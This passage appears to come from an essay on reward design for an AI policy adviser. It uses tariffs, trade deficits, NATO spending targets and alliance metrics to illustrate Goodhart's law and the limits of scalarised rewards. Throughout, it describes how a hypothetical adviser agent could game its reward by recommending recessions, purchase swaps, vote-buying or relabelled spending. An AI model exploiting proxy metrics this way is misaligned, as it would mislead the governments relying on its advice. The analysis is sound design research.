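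These concerns are serious, but net foreign debt, the share of critical inputs that come from a rival, and manufacturing output measure them more directly than the trade balance does. For example, a country may depend entirely on a rival for a mineral so cheap that it hardly affects the trade balance. Designers who worry about dependence could reward a wider choice of suppliers. This would have its own loopholes, but it would not reward a recession, as targeting the trade balance can.

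### Tariffs on China and imports from Vietnam

In 2018 the United States began imposing broad tariffs on Chinese goods, partly to shrink its goods deficit with China, which was about $420 billion. By 2025 this deficit had fallen to $202.1 billion. Over the same period the deficit with Vietnam rose from about $40 billion to $178.2 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that in 2025 the deficit with China shrank by $93.4 billion, while the deficit with Vietnam grew by $54.7 billion and the deficit with Taiwan by $73.0 billion. The total US goods deficit grew by $25.5 billion that year.

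Much of this shift reflected real changes in what Americans bought and where it was made, rather than evasion. Taiwan makes the chips and servers that American data centres were buying, and some factories moved to Vietnam. Other goods were shipped from China through Vietnam, or assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts. Trade statistics assign a product's whole value to the country of origin, which is usually where the last substantial production step took place. If a $100 phone contains $80 of Chinese parts, moving its final assembly from China to Vietnam cuts recorded imports from China by $100, but the value that comes from China falls by only $20.

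USTR evidently regards transshipment as a real problem. Its November 2026 findings on Vietnam, as the National Law Review summarises them, cite encouraging the practice from non-market economies or failing to address it. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because exporters who wanted to avoid the tariff could change a product's origin on paper. If an adviser were rewarded for the trade balance with one rival, the same response would raise its reward even though its policy had failed.

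### The Phase One purchase targets

In the Phase One agreement, signed with the United States in January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the purchases, found that China bought about 57% of the total it had committed to. This was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic stopped most travel, and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX held back aircraft sales, so we can't tell from the shortfall alone how much of it was due to China's unwillingness to buy.

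The purchase targets were vulnerable to the causal variant of Goodhart's law, although the episode is not itself a case of the law because China missed the targets. China could have met its farm quota by buying soybeans from the United States instead of Brazil. Brazil would then have sold more to America's other customers, and total American exports might hardly have changed. Rewarding an adviser for meeting purchase targets would encourage it to recommend such a swap.

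### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. To set them, USTR worked out the tariff that would supposedly bring goods trade with each country into balance. Let $m$ be American imports from the country and $x$ American exports to it. A tariff increase of $\Delta\tau$ raises import prices by a fraction $\varphi\,\Delta\tau$, where $\varphi$ is the share of the tariff that buyers end up paying. Buyers then reduce their imports by a fraction $\varepsilon\varphi\,\Delta\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly they respond to price. Setting the value of that reduction equal to the deficit, $m - x$, gives

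$$\Delta\tau = \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon\,\varphi\,m}$$

USTR set $\varepsilon$ to 4 and $\varphi$ to 0.25. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. The administration presented this ratio as the tariff that the other country was charging the United States, and halved it.

Treasury & Risk (2025) puts the US trade deficit with China at $295 billion, on imports of $438 billion. The deficit was therefore about 67% of imports, and Trump announced a tariff of half that, rounded up to 34%. According to Fortune (2025), the tariff was a flat 10% for countries with which the United States had a surplus and for those where the formula gave a lower rate.

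USTR said in its defence that it could not realistically add up the effects of tens of thousands of tariffs, regulations and taxes in every country, so it used the deficit as a proxy for their combined effect. The argument has some merit, because a safety rule written to keep out American cars reduces American exports without appearing in any tariff schedule. According to news reports cited by the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group, officials had drafted other formulas to account for such barriers, and Trump chose the one based on deficits.

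Economists objected that bilateral deficits have many causes other than trade barriers, such as geography. The formula gave Lesotho 99%, which was halved to a tariff of 50%, one of the highest rates in the world. Lesotho sells clothing and diamonds to Americans, and its people are too poor to buy much in return. This is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The deficit ratio is the sum of the effect of trade barriers and the effect of everything else, and the countries with the highest ratios tend to be those where the other causes have an unusually large effect.

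Economists at the American Enterprise Institute found a further error that they say inflated the rates fourfold. The formula should use the effect of a tariff on the price that importers pay, which is close to one for one. The Tax Foundation notes that USTR justified its low figure with evidence on retail prices, which rise less because shops absorb part of the cost. With $\varphi$ near 1, China's ratio falls from 67% to about 17%. Half of that is less than 10%, so China would have faced only the minimum tariff. USTR's explanation also cited recent evidence that $\varepsilon$ is near 2 in the long run, and using 2 instead of 4 would have doubled every rate. The rates therefore depended more on the choice of these two numbers than on any country's trade barriers.

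The formula would have been unreliable even with correct values. It holds exchange rates fixed and leaves out retaliation. It also leaves out the option of buying from a third country, which had already made the tariffs on China less effective. Lucas's objection applies here too, because USTR used responses estimated under earlier policies to predict the effects of much larger tariffs.

### Stockpiles and gold

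American firms stocked up on imports before the tariffs took effect, and the monthly goods deficit reached $158.7 billion in March 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Почему дефицит торгового баланса США вновь на максимуме* (2026). By October the deficit in goods and services together had dropped to $29.4 billion, the smallest since June 2009 (Sharecast News, 2026). The prospect of tariffs therefore first raised the deficit they were supposed to lower, and some of the later fall occurred because firms had bought early.

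Gold added to the swings. Dealers shipped bars to New York in early 2025 in case the tariffs covered gold, and much gold later left the country. Over the year, imports of finished metal shapes, a category that includes gold bars, rose by $53.6 billion, and exports of nonmonetary gold rose by $49.7 billion. A higher gold price accounts for part of both increases. Moving a bar from one vault to another creates almost no jobs or output, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis removes trade in gold when it calculates GDP and substitutes the difference between domestic production and industrial use.

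A designer could copy that correction, but medicines or machine parts bought three months early look the same in the statistics as any others. These swings fit the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The government's action changed when importers bought goods, which moved the deficit without much change in what Americans made or bought, even though importers were not trying to manipulate it.

Comparisons with the previous year carried the distortion into 2026. The deficit for January and February was 54.8% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to official data cited in the Republic of Türkiye Ministry of Trade's *Goods and Services Deficit in the US was 57.3 Billion Dollars* (2026). The fall was 29.6% for the year up to July, 19.9% up to August and 12.2% up to September. An agent rewarded for year-over-year improvement would have earned most of its reward in the first months, largely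 because the deficit had been so large in early 2025.

### The tariffs and the deficit in late 2026

Trump declared trade deficits a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and used the Act to impose the April tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act gives the president no authority to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

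Trump announced a 10% tariff the same day, this time under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for at most 150 days when the country has a serious balance-of-payments problem. The Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 on 7 May that this tariff was unlawful too. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the majority found that none of the conditions the president had identified, including a large trade deficit and a current-account deficit, was a "balance-of-payments deficit" in the sense Congress meant in 1974. The court declined to block the tariff for everyone, and the government appealed the next day (Kelley Drye, *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful*, 2026).

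The administration then turned to Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair practices by other countries. It first imposed tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). On 25 November 2026 it proposed further tariffs on 14 economies over excess factory capacity, with hearings to begin in January 2027. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer still complained of distorted trade balances and a weakened manufacturing base.

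The official justification has changed repeatedly, while the proposed rates are close to those the Supreme Court struck down. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) shows the main rate unchanged at 15% for the EU, Japan and South Korea, and at 20% for China. Many of the rates struck down had been negotiated rather than set by the formula. An outsider would therefore have trouble inferring the government's true objective from its stated reasons.

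The overall deficit barely changed in the first year of the tariffs, falling from $903.5 billion in 2024 to $901.5 billion in 2025. It then grew in 2026. The deficit for September was $105.0 billion, and the average for July to September was $36.5 billion a month higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Deficit Narrows in September as Imports Set Records* (2026).

The tariffs may have had some effect despite these totals. Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimated that the 2025 goods deficit would have been $194 billion smaller if imports of AI products had grown only as fast as other imports (reported by Fortune and cited in UA.News' *US goods imports hit record $365.3 billion in October*). Imports of cars and parts fell by $52.0 billion that year, perhaps because of tariffs. The saving identity makes the overall result less surprising. American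 firms sharply increased their investment in data centres, and unless saving rose to match, the extra money had to come from abroad.

### From governments to agents

The administration wanted the data centres as well as a smaller deficit, so it exempted most of their equipment from tariffs. Waugh calculates that AI-related imports faced an average tariff of 2.44% in September 2026, against 9.25% for other goods. An agent rewarded only for the balance would have had no reason to exempt this equipment, and might have taxed computers first because their imports were growing fastest. Governments' restraint is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would behave. Officials also answer to courts and voters, and can try far fewer tariff schedules in a term of office than an agent can in a simulator.

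The record is better evidence about the conditions an adviser would face than about how the adviser would behave. Exporters would reroute goods and importers would stockpile them no matter who had recommended the tariff, but the record cannot show how often a trained agent would exploit such responses, or how large the losses would be. Each episode happened only once, with a pandemic or an investment boom during it, and nobody knows what the deficit would have been without the tariffs. Some governments have deliberately reduced demand at home to correct an external deficit, as Britain did repeatedly in the 1950s and 1960s. Britain did this when its foreign reserves were under pressure and eased off once the pressure had passed, whereas an agent rewarded only for the trade balance would have no reason to ease off.

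The policies an agent finds also depend on its simulator. If the simulator has only two countries, the agent can't learn that goods will arrive through a third, and if simulated firms never anticipate a tariff, they won't stockpile. A designer can check the simulator by imposing the tariffs of 2018 and 2025 and seeing whether imports from Vietnam rise and orders jump before the tariffs begin. If neither happens, a good score in that simulator is weak evidence that the advice would work.

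## Alliance stability: how it is measured and what happened when allies targeted a number

Statisticians have no agreed way to calculate the stability of an alliance, as they broadly do for a trade balance. "Stability" can mean at least four things: the treaty stays in force, the members keep their promises, the members agree with each other, or outsiders do not attack them. Governments mostly want safety from attack and value the other three as ways to achieve it.

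An alliance can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Britain and Portugal have been allies since 1373, but Britain did not fight for Portugal when India seized Goa in 1961. The Warsaw Pact lasted 36 years, partly because Soviet troops crushed Hungary's attempt to leave it in 1956. Britain and France declared war on Germany in 1939, as they had promised Poland, but their promise had not deterred Germany from invading. NATO's members quarrelled bitterly over Iraq in 2003, but no country invaded any of them as a result.

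### Treaties and promises

The main record of alliance treaties is the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP), which Leeds, Ritter and colleagues introduced in 2002. For each military alliance since 1815, it records when the treaty began and ended, and whether the members promised to defend each other, to join in an attack, to stay neutral, not to attack each other, or only to consult. Duration is easy to calculate from these dates, but it doesn't show whether an alliance has survived several crises or never faced one.

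Estimates of how often allies keep their promises in war depend heavily on how researchers count. Alan Sabrosky's *Interstate Alliances* (1980) found that states fought alongside an ally at war in only 27% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell's *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) checked what each treaty required. For instance, a pact against one named enemy does not oblige members to fight another. By this measure, allies kept their promises about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) extended the record to 2003 and found a rate of 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards.

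An adviser could raise either measure without making anyone safer. For example, a hypothetical adviser rewarded for duration could recommend never asking an ally for troops or bases, because a refusal might start a quarrel. The treaty would survive, but the government would not discover until a war that no help was coming. An adviser rewarded for the share of promises kept could recommend replacing a defence pact with a promise to consult, which is almost impossible to break. If its designers then added points for stronger obligations, it could recommend defence guarantees for every neighbour, including one about to start a war.

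Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes a trade-off between two fears: abandonment, in which a state's ally fails to help it, and entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. A firm commitment makes abandonment less likely, but it makes entrapment more likely because the ally can take risks more safely. Rewards based on an alliance's duration or on kept promises measure only abandonment. A state that follows its ally into a ruinous war has preserved the alliance and kept its promise, as Germany did after backing Austria-Hungary in July 1914, although historians disagree about which of the two dragged the other in.

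Ending an alliance can also be sensible. *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (Walt, 1997) lists changes in the threat, doubts about whether allies would help, and changes in domestic politics among the causes of collapse. *Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun, 2007) found that states were more likely to break an agreement early when something, such as a shift in power, had changed its value to them. An adviser rewarded for how long alliances last would keep an ally even after it had begun to provoke more enemies than it deterred.

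### Shared allies and shared votes

Political scientists also estimate how far two states' interests agree. The S score, which Signorino and Ritter (1999) proposed in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b*, compares their alliances with everyone else. For each other country $k$, researchers commonly score a state's tie as 3 for a defence pact, 2 for a neutrality or nonaggression pact, 1 for a promise to consult, and 0 for nothing. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two states' scores and there are $N$ other countries, then in the unweighted version

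$$S = 1 - \frac{2}{3N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}|a_k - b_k|$$

which runs from −1 for opposite alliances to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose there are 100 other countries, and states A and B each have defence pacts with five of them but share none. The differences add up to 30, so $S$ is 0.8. The score is high because neither state has a tie with the remaining 90 countries. *Choice or Circumstance?* (Frank Häge, 2011) proposes a correction for this weakness. An adviser to A could raise the score to 0.9 by recommending either that A abandon its five allies or that it guarantee B's five as well, though the second option might draw A into five more wars.

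Votes in the United Nations General Assembly change more often than treaties do. Counting how often two states vote alike is misleading, however, because the agenda changes. If they agree on 60 of 100 votes one year, and the Assembly adds 50 uncontroversial resolutions the next, their agreement rises from 60% to 73% although neither has changed its mind. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, address this by placing each state on a single scale. State $i$'s support for resolution $v$ in year $t$ is

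$$z_{itv} = \beta_v\,\theta_{it} + \varepsilon_{itv}$$

where $\theta_{it}$ is the state's position, or ideal point, $\beta_v$ measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the scale, and $\varepsilon_{itv}$ is noise. The state votes no if its support falls below one threshold, yes if it exceeds a higher one, and abstains in between. The Assembly votes on some resolutions with the same content year after year, and these fix the scale over time.

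Ideal points handle a changing agenda much better than raw agreement does, but governments may sell their votes. Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up little by changing its vote. An adviser rewarded for closer ideal points could recommend trading aid for votes without making the recipients any more willing to fight for the donor. There is some evidence of such trades in the Security Council, which is smaller and more powerful. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that US aid to a country rose by an average of 59% while it held a rotating seat.

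### NATO's spending target

NATO's members have spent two decades targeting the share of GDP that each spends on defence, whereas no government is known to have targeted an S score. NATO defence ministers set a guideline of 2% in 2006. Heads of government adopted it at their Wales summit in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and added that a fifth of defence spending should go on major equipment and related research. At The Hague in June 2025, the allies committed to 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for wider purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks.

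The share depends on what counts as defence. NATO's core definition includes retired soldiers' pensions but excludes civil defence, such as air-raid shelters. The share also rises when GDP falls faster than spending. When the pandemic shrank economies in 2020, Albania, Croatia, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain all spent less on defence in real terms, but the share rose in all five (NATO, 2025). Spain cut its spending by 1.5%, and its share rose from 0.90% to 1.00%. A recession would therefore have raised an adviser's reward here too.

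In June 2025 NATO forecast that 16 allies would spend between 2.00% and 2.06% of GDP on defence that year. Thirteen of them had been below 2% the year before. This cluster suggests that governments were aiming for 2%, but they could have reached it by spending more or by counting more of their existing spending as defence.

Later figures help to separate the two. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, still counted every ally with armed forces as having reached 2% in 2025. NATO then replaced governments' plans with data on what they had spent. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that Czechia (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%) had missed the target. All three were in the cluster of 16, and the other 13 stayed above 2%, so most of the cluster seems to have really spent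 the money on things that NATO accepts as defence.

Slovenia reported spending 2% of GDP on defence largely by counting projects that NATO did not accept. Its defence ministry had expected to spend 1.53% in 2025, according to MNI, a financial news service. The government then promised 2% and reported 2.01%. CE Report's *Mark Rutte accuses Slovenia of letting down NATO's collective security* describes a letter of 5 May 2026 in which NATO's secretary general told the prime minister that the total included projects outside the agreed definition. Without them the share was about 1.6%, a gap of around €300 million. According to Dnevnik.hr's *Rutte žestoko udario po Sloveniji*, the ministry had counted investments by other ministries and state-owned companies. The reported share was about half a percentage point above the ministry's earlier forecast, but the share NATO accepted was only slightly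 above it.

The prime minister's office replied that security also depends on energy supplies, critical infrastructure and protection from cyberattacks. This is reasonable, since armies need usable bridges to move, but a wider definition lets a government relabel more of its existing spending as defence. The Government of Slovenia's *Statement by the Prime Minister, Robert Golob* (2025) had listed the healthcare system among the "wider defence areas" on which the government planned to spend 1.5% of GDP.

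The Hague commitment gives such spending an official category. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 allies will meet the 1.5% guideline in 2026, nine years early, while only five will reach 3.5% on core defence. ICDS notes that NATO's official figures leave out progress on the 1.5%, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is new. The Sofia Globe's *European Allies and Canada are already investing about 4% of their GDP* reports that Rutte presented a combined figure of about 4% of GDP for Europe and Canada at the Ankara summit in July 2026. Core defence accounts for 2.53% of GDP, and the rest falls under the 1.5% category, which is the hardest to check.

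The allies also preserved agreement at the Hague summit by avoiding hard questions. OSW's *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), from a Warsaw research institute, calls the meeting minimalist and says its five-point declaration, the shortest on record, was meant to avoid contentious issues between the Trump administration and the other allies. A measure of harmony based on summit declarations would have scored the summit highly. A year later the allies were arguing over Iran and Greenland, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026). Defence spending in Europe and Canada had meanwhile grown by nearly 20% in a year, so an adviser rewarded for spending would have judged the alliance very differently from one rewarded for agreement.

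### What the money bought

Spending is an input, and it can take years to produce forces that can fight. Bulgaria's spending jumped from 1.45% of GDP in 2018 to 3.14% in 2019, when it paid for eight American fighter jets at once, and then fell to 1.59%. The first jet arrived in 2025. A low share can also hide a large contribution. Denmark spent 1.15% of GDP in 2014, although it had lost more soldiers in Afghanistan, relative to its population, than almost any other ally.

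The equipment guideline corrects for part of this, because a government can't meet it by spending on pensions or salaries. CSIS calculates that the average ally devoted 13% of its defence budget to equipment in 2014 and nearly 32% in 2025, while the share for personnel fell from almost 60% to 35%. This is probably the best public evidence that the extra money has improved what allies could do in a war. But the guideline measures how the budget is divided, not its size. Norway spends more per head on defence than the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025), yet ICDS expects it to be the only ally to miss the equipment guideline in 2026. Albania will devote half its defence budget to equipment, although its defence spending barely reaches 2% of GDP.

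Buying equipment also does not guarantee that it arrives. ICDS lists the cancellation of a joint European combat aircraft and of a German frigate project among recent setbacks.

NATO also gives each ally capability targets, which describe the forces it should provide and so come closer to what the alliance needs. Spain relied on the distinction between capability and spending targets in 2025, when Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told Rutte that spending 5% of GDP "is not necessary to fulfil our commitments to the Alliance" (De La Feld, 2025, *Spain rejects 5 per cent of GDP target in military spending*). Spain thought 2.1% would be enough, while NATO held to 3.5%. Sánchez defended the resulting compromise as "constructive ambiguity" (Veronese, *Nato, Sanchez, and the mystery of the Spanish quota*). The detailed capability targets are secret, so the public can't check whose estimate is better.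 Spending as a percentage of GDP is a cruder measure, but it can be published.

### The case for a crude target

Defenders of the target can point to a large rise in spending. According to NATO, European allies and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025. Three allies met the 2% guideline in 2014, seven in 2022 and, even after the revision, 28 in 2025.

Russia's behaviour could explain much of this. CSIS reports that real spending by European allies and Canada grew by 33% between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. That is under 4% a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and over 15% a year after it. The same 2% guideline was in force for nearly the whole period. Some of the later growth comes from Finland and Sweden joining, but without them it would still have been about 14% a year. The largest increases since 2014 were in Lithuania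 and Latvia, which border Russia.

Belgium, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain all planned to spend exactly 2.00% in 2025, which required real increases of between 29% and 69% in a single year. The target, together with American pressure to meet it, very probably led them to this figure. Fear of Russia does not explain it, and all four countries are far from the Russian border. Pressure also seems to have worked on allies that missed the target. Metro's *NAVO* (2026) reports that Albania was at risk of losing the right to host the next summit, and that both Albania and Czechia then raised their spending to just over 2% for 2026.

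The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in June 2026 that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other allies met their spending targets. If missing the target makes the United States less willing to defend its allies, then meeting it contributes to deterrence directly, whatever the money buys. This benefit depends on credible figures, which is one reason Slovenia's accounting mattered even though the alliance could easily afford the missing €300 million. Topky's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky* quotes Rutte as saying that the three countries' combined shortfall was $800 million, which he called marginal against a total of $571 billion.

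By his figures, an adviser rewarded for the number of allies spending above 2% of GDP could add three allies to its count for $800 million, but would gain nothing from a far larger increase by Germany or Poland, which were already above 2%. Rewarding total spending would remove the incentive to push allies over the threshold, but the adviser could then ignore small allies, including those an attacker would reach first.

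### Too few wars to check the measures

A designer can't tell which of these measures best predicts safety from attack, because there have been too few attacks to compare them. Between 1949 and the Ankara summit, no state invaded a NATO member within the area that the treaty covers. If the risk was the same every year, 77 years without an invasion is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any yearly risk from almost zero to about 3.8%. At 3.8%, an invasion within the next 18 years would be about as likely as not.

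Comparing two kinds of advice takes far more data. Suppose one adviser's recommendations would keep the yearly risk of war at 1% and another's would halve it. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 4,700 years of observation under each adviser. Pooling many alliances adds observations, but they are not independent, because one world war involves dozens of states at once. Older cases also come from a world without nuclear weapons. The share of promises kept fell from 66% to 22% after 1945, which suggests the older record may be a poor guide to the present.

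The wars that did happen are also a biased sample. Alastair Smith (1995), in *Alliance Formation and War*, argued that an attacker considers whether its victim's allies will fight. Attackers tend to strike where they expect the allies to stay out, so wars disproportionately test weak alliances. An alliance strong enough to deter every attack leaves no record of promises kept in war, and looks the same in the data as one that nobody wanted to attack.

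Because wars are rare, researchers study more common events. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, used militarised disputes, which include threats and border clashes as well as wars. She found that a state was less likely to become a target if allies had promised to defend it, and that a challenger was more likely to start a dispute if others had promised to help it or stay neutral. This is evidence that a treaty's content matters, and it favours recording obligations over counting years. But disputes are a proxy for war, and a strong guarantee could reduce minor clashes while making the rare war much larger.

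Researchers can run simulated wars as many times as they like, including with artificial agents in place of generals, but the results depend on the designers' assumptions about when states fight. Some requirements of deterrence can be tested in peacetime. An unannounced exercise shows within days whether a brigade can reach the border with working vehicles and enough ammunition, but not whether the government would send it there in a war.

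## Combining several political goals into one number

A government usually wants both a healthy trade balance and a stable alliance, but sometimes it can't have both. For example, it may have to open its market to an ally's farmers to keep the alliance, even if the extra imports worsen the trade balance. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single number, so an adviser's designers have to combine the two goals into one, a step called scalarisation. The method they choose can change the adviser's recommendation even if they have measured both goals perfectly.

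### Rescaling, weighting and combining

Suppose an adviser is comparing three government policies. P pushes exports hard, even when allies object, and spends little on common defence. Q opens the home market to allies and pays for joint forces. R does some of each. The simulator predicts a trade surplus of 4% of GDP under P, a deficit of 1% under Q and a surplus of 1.3% under R.

The trade balance and alliance stability have no common unit, so the designers rescale both to run from 0 to 1, as Kong and colleagues did in *TradeWar*. If the trade balance range runs from −5% to +5% of GDP, and a larger surplus always counts as better, P scores 0.90, Q 0.40 and R 0.63. Suppose the designers' measure of alliance stability gives P 0.50, Q 0.90 and R 0.68.

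They then choose a weight $w$ for the alliance, between 0 and 1, and add up the scores:

$$\text{index} = w \cdot \text{alliance} + (1-w)\cdot \text{trade}$$

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.655 | P |
| Weight of 0.6 on the alliance | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.660 | Q |
| Equal weights, wider trade range | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.623 | Q |
| Worse of the two scores | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.630 | R |

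In the third row, the designers widen the trade range to −10% to +10% of GDP. Each trade score becomes 0.25 plus half its old value, so the gaps between the options' trade scores shrink by half. This has the same effect as halving the weight on trade, so the adviser now recommends Q even though the stated weights are still equal.

Other ways of rescaling have their own side effects. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists nine methods, including replacing scores with ranks. Ranking stops extreme values from distorting the index but discards the distances between options. Some designers set the range by the best and worst options being compared. Adding an option with a ruinous trade balance would then widen the range and reduce the influence of trade, even though nobody would choose that option.

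Weighted sums also let a high score on one goal make up for a very low score on another. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Their sums are equal, but their geometric means (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) are 2.14 and 6. The tax planner's reward, equality times productivity, works like a geometric mean with equal weights. Of the three policies here, P has the highest geometric mean when the weights are equal, but R has the highest when the alliance has a weight of 0.6.

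### Why no weighted sum chooses R

Neither P nor Q beats R on both goals, so R is undominated. Yet no value of $w$ gives R the highest index. R's index is $0.63 + 0.05w$, while P's is $0.90 - 0.40w$ and Q's is $0.40 + 0.50w$. R's index is higher than P's only if $w$ is above 0.60, and higher than Q's only if $w$ is below about 0.51.

On a graph of the two scores, R lies below the straight line from P to Q. At R's alliance score of 0.68, the line is at a trade score of 0.675, while R has only 0.63. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that no linear weighting ranks an option highest if it lies where the boundary of undominated options curves inwards. An adviser trained on a weighted sum would therefore never recommend the compromise R, whatever the weights.

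A defender of weighted sums can reply that R should be rejected. A lottery with a 55% chance of P and a 45% chance of Q has average scores of 0.68 and 0.675, which match R on the alliance and beat it on trade. A government that makes many such small decisions could do better by mixing P and Q than by always choosing R. But a government that decides once about its main alliance will get the scores of either P or Q, not their average.

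The same distinction matters for an adviser rewarded for the worse of the two scores. If the reward function takes the worse score in each run, the lottery earns 0.455 on average and R earns 0.63. If it averages each goal's score over many runs and then takes the worse average, the lottery earns 0.675, more than R.

### Weights as political decisions

Moving from P to Q raises alliance stability by 0.40 points and lowers the trade balance by 0.50. Q is the better choice only if a point of alliance stability is worth more than 1.25 points of trade balance, meaning a weight above 5/9 on alliance stability. Economists and generals can estimate the two changes more accurately, but no measurement can show whether alliance stability is worth that much. People near an exposed border and export workers may disagree about it.

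The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which give trade three quarters of the total weight if an index contains three trade indicators and one alliance indicator. Designers sometimes give less weight to correlated indicators to avoid counting the same thing twice, but those indicators may matter for different reasons.

Statistical methods don't settle which weights to use. In one example, the OECD ranks 23 countries on technology using several sets of weights. Patents receive 17% of the weight under factor analysis, which sets weights by how the indicators vary together, and 9% under a method based on experts' pairwise comparisons. South Korea comes second with the experts' weights and fifth with equal weights, and the Netherlands ranges from sixth to eleventh. Finland comes first every time, so a recommendation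 can stay the same when the weights change if one option is clearly ahead.

The OECD consulted an expert group on the weights for its Fiscal Advocacy Index. Experts can explain how an indicator behaves, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much trade the public should give up for an alliance.

A weight in a sum is also easy to misunderstand. A minister who says the alliance matters twice as much as trade may mean it should come first whenever the two conflict. But in a weighted sum, one alliance point counts as much as two trade points, so an adviser trained to maximize the sum will sacrifice the alliance whenever the gain in trade is large enough.

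### Arguments for a single number

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved the classic theorem in favour of adding up individuals' utilities, the numbers that represent how much each person values each outcome. Suppose each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the group does too. Suppose also that whenever two gambles have the same expected utility for every person, they have the same expected utility for the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

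This theorem supports adding up people's utilities, not indicators. If every citizen judged government policies by the worse of the two scores, R would have the highest total utility, although no weighting of the indicators gives it the highest weighted sum. The theorem also doesn't supply the weights for each person. Multiplying one person's utility numbers by ten doesn't change any of their choices, so choices alone can't show how much each person should count.

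As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorems had little relevance to social ethics. Utilities inferred from choices between gambles need not measure how well off people are. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to people who cannot rank every pair of options. The result is a set of weighted sums instead of a single one, and these sums may rank P and Q differently.

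In reinforcement learning, the corresponding claim is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this is true exactly when preferences satisfy five conditions. Their result covers Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest observation and action, and lets the discount factor vary from step to step. The political examples in the table illustrate preferences that would break each condition.

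| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | You can rank any two prospects or call them equally good | A minister cannot say whether a safer border is worth a closed factory |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majority votes that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options leaves their order unchanged | A minimum for the average alliance score |
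| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of losing the alliance, however small |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier event can shrink the difference between two futures by a factor, but cannot reverse it | Favouring whichever ally lost the last dispute |

A government that sets a minimum for one goal can violate the independence condition, as the three policies show. Suppose it wants the best trade balance possible, as long as the average alliance score is at least 0.60. It must choose R over P, because P scores only 0.50 on the alliance. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether Q replaces whichever policy the government chooses. R and Q together average 0.79 on the alliance and 0.515 on trade, while P and Q together average 0.70 and 0.65. Both pairs meet the minimum, so the government prefers the one with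 P for its higher trade score. Its preference has reversed, although the coin toss affected both options equally.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that such constrained goals don't always meet their definition of a goal. Someone who finds the minimum sensible could equally conclude that independence is too strict a condition for this government. The proof identifies which preferences a reward can represent, without establishing that a government ought to have them.

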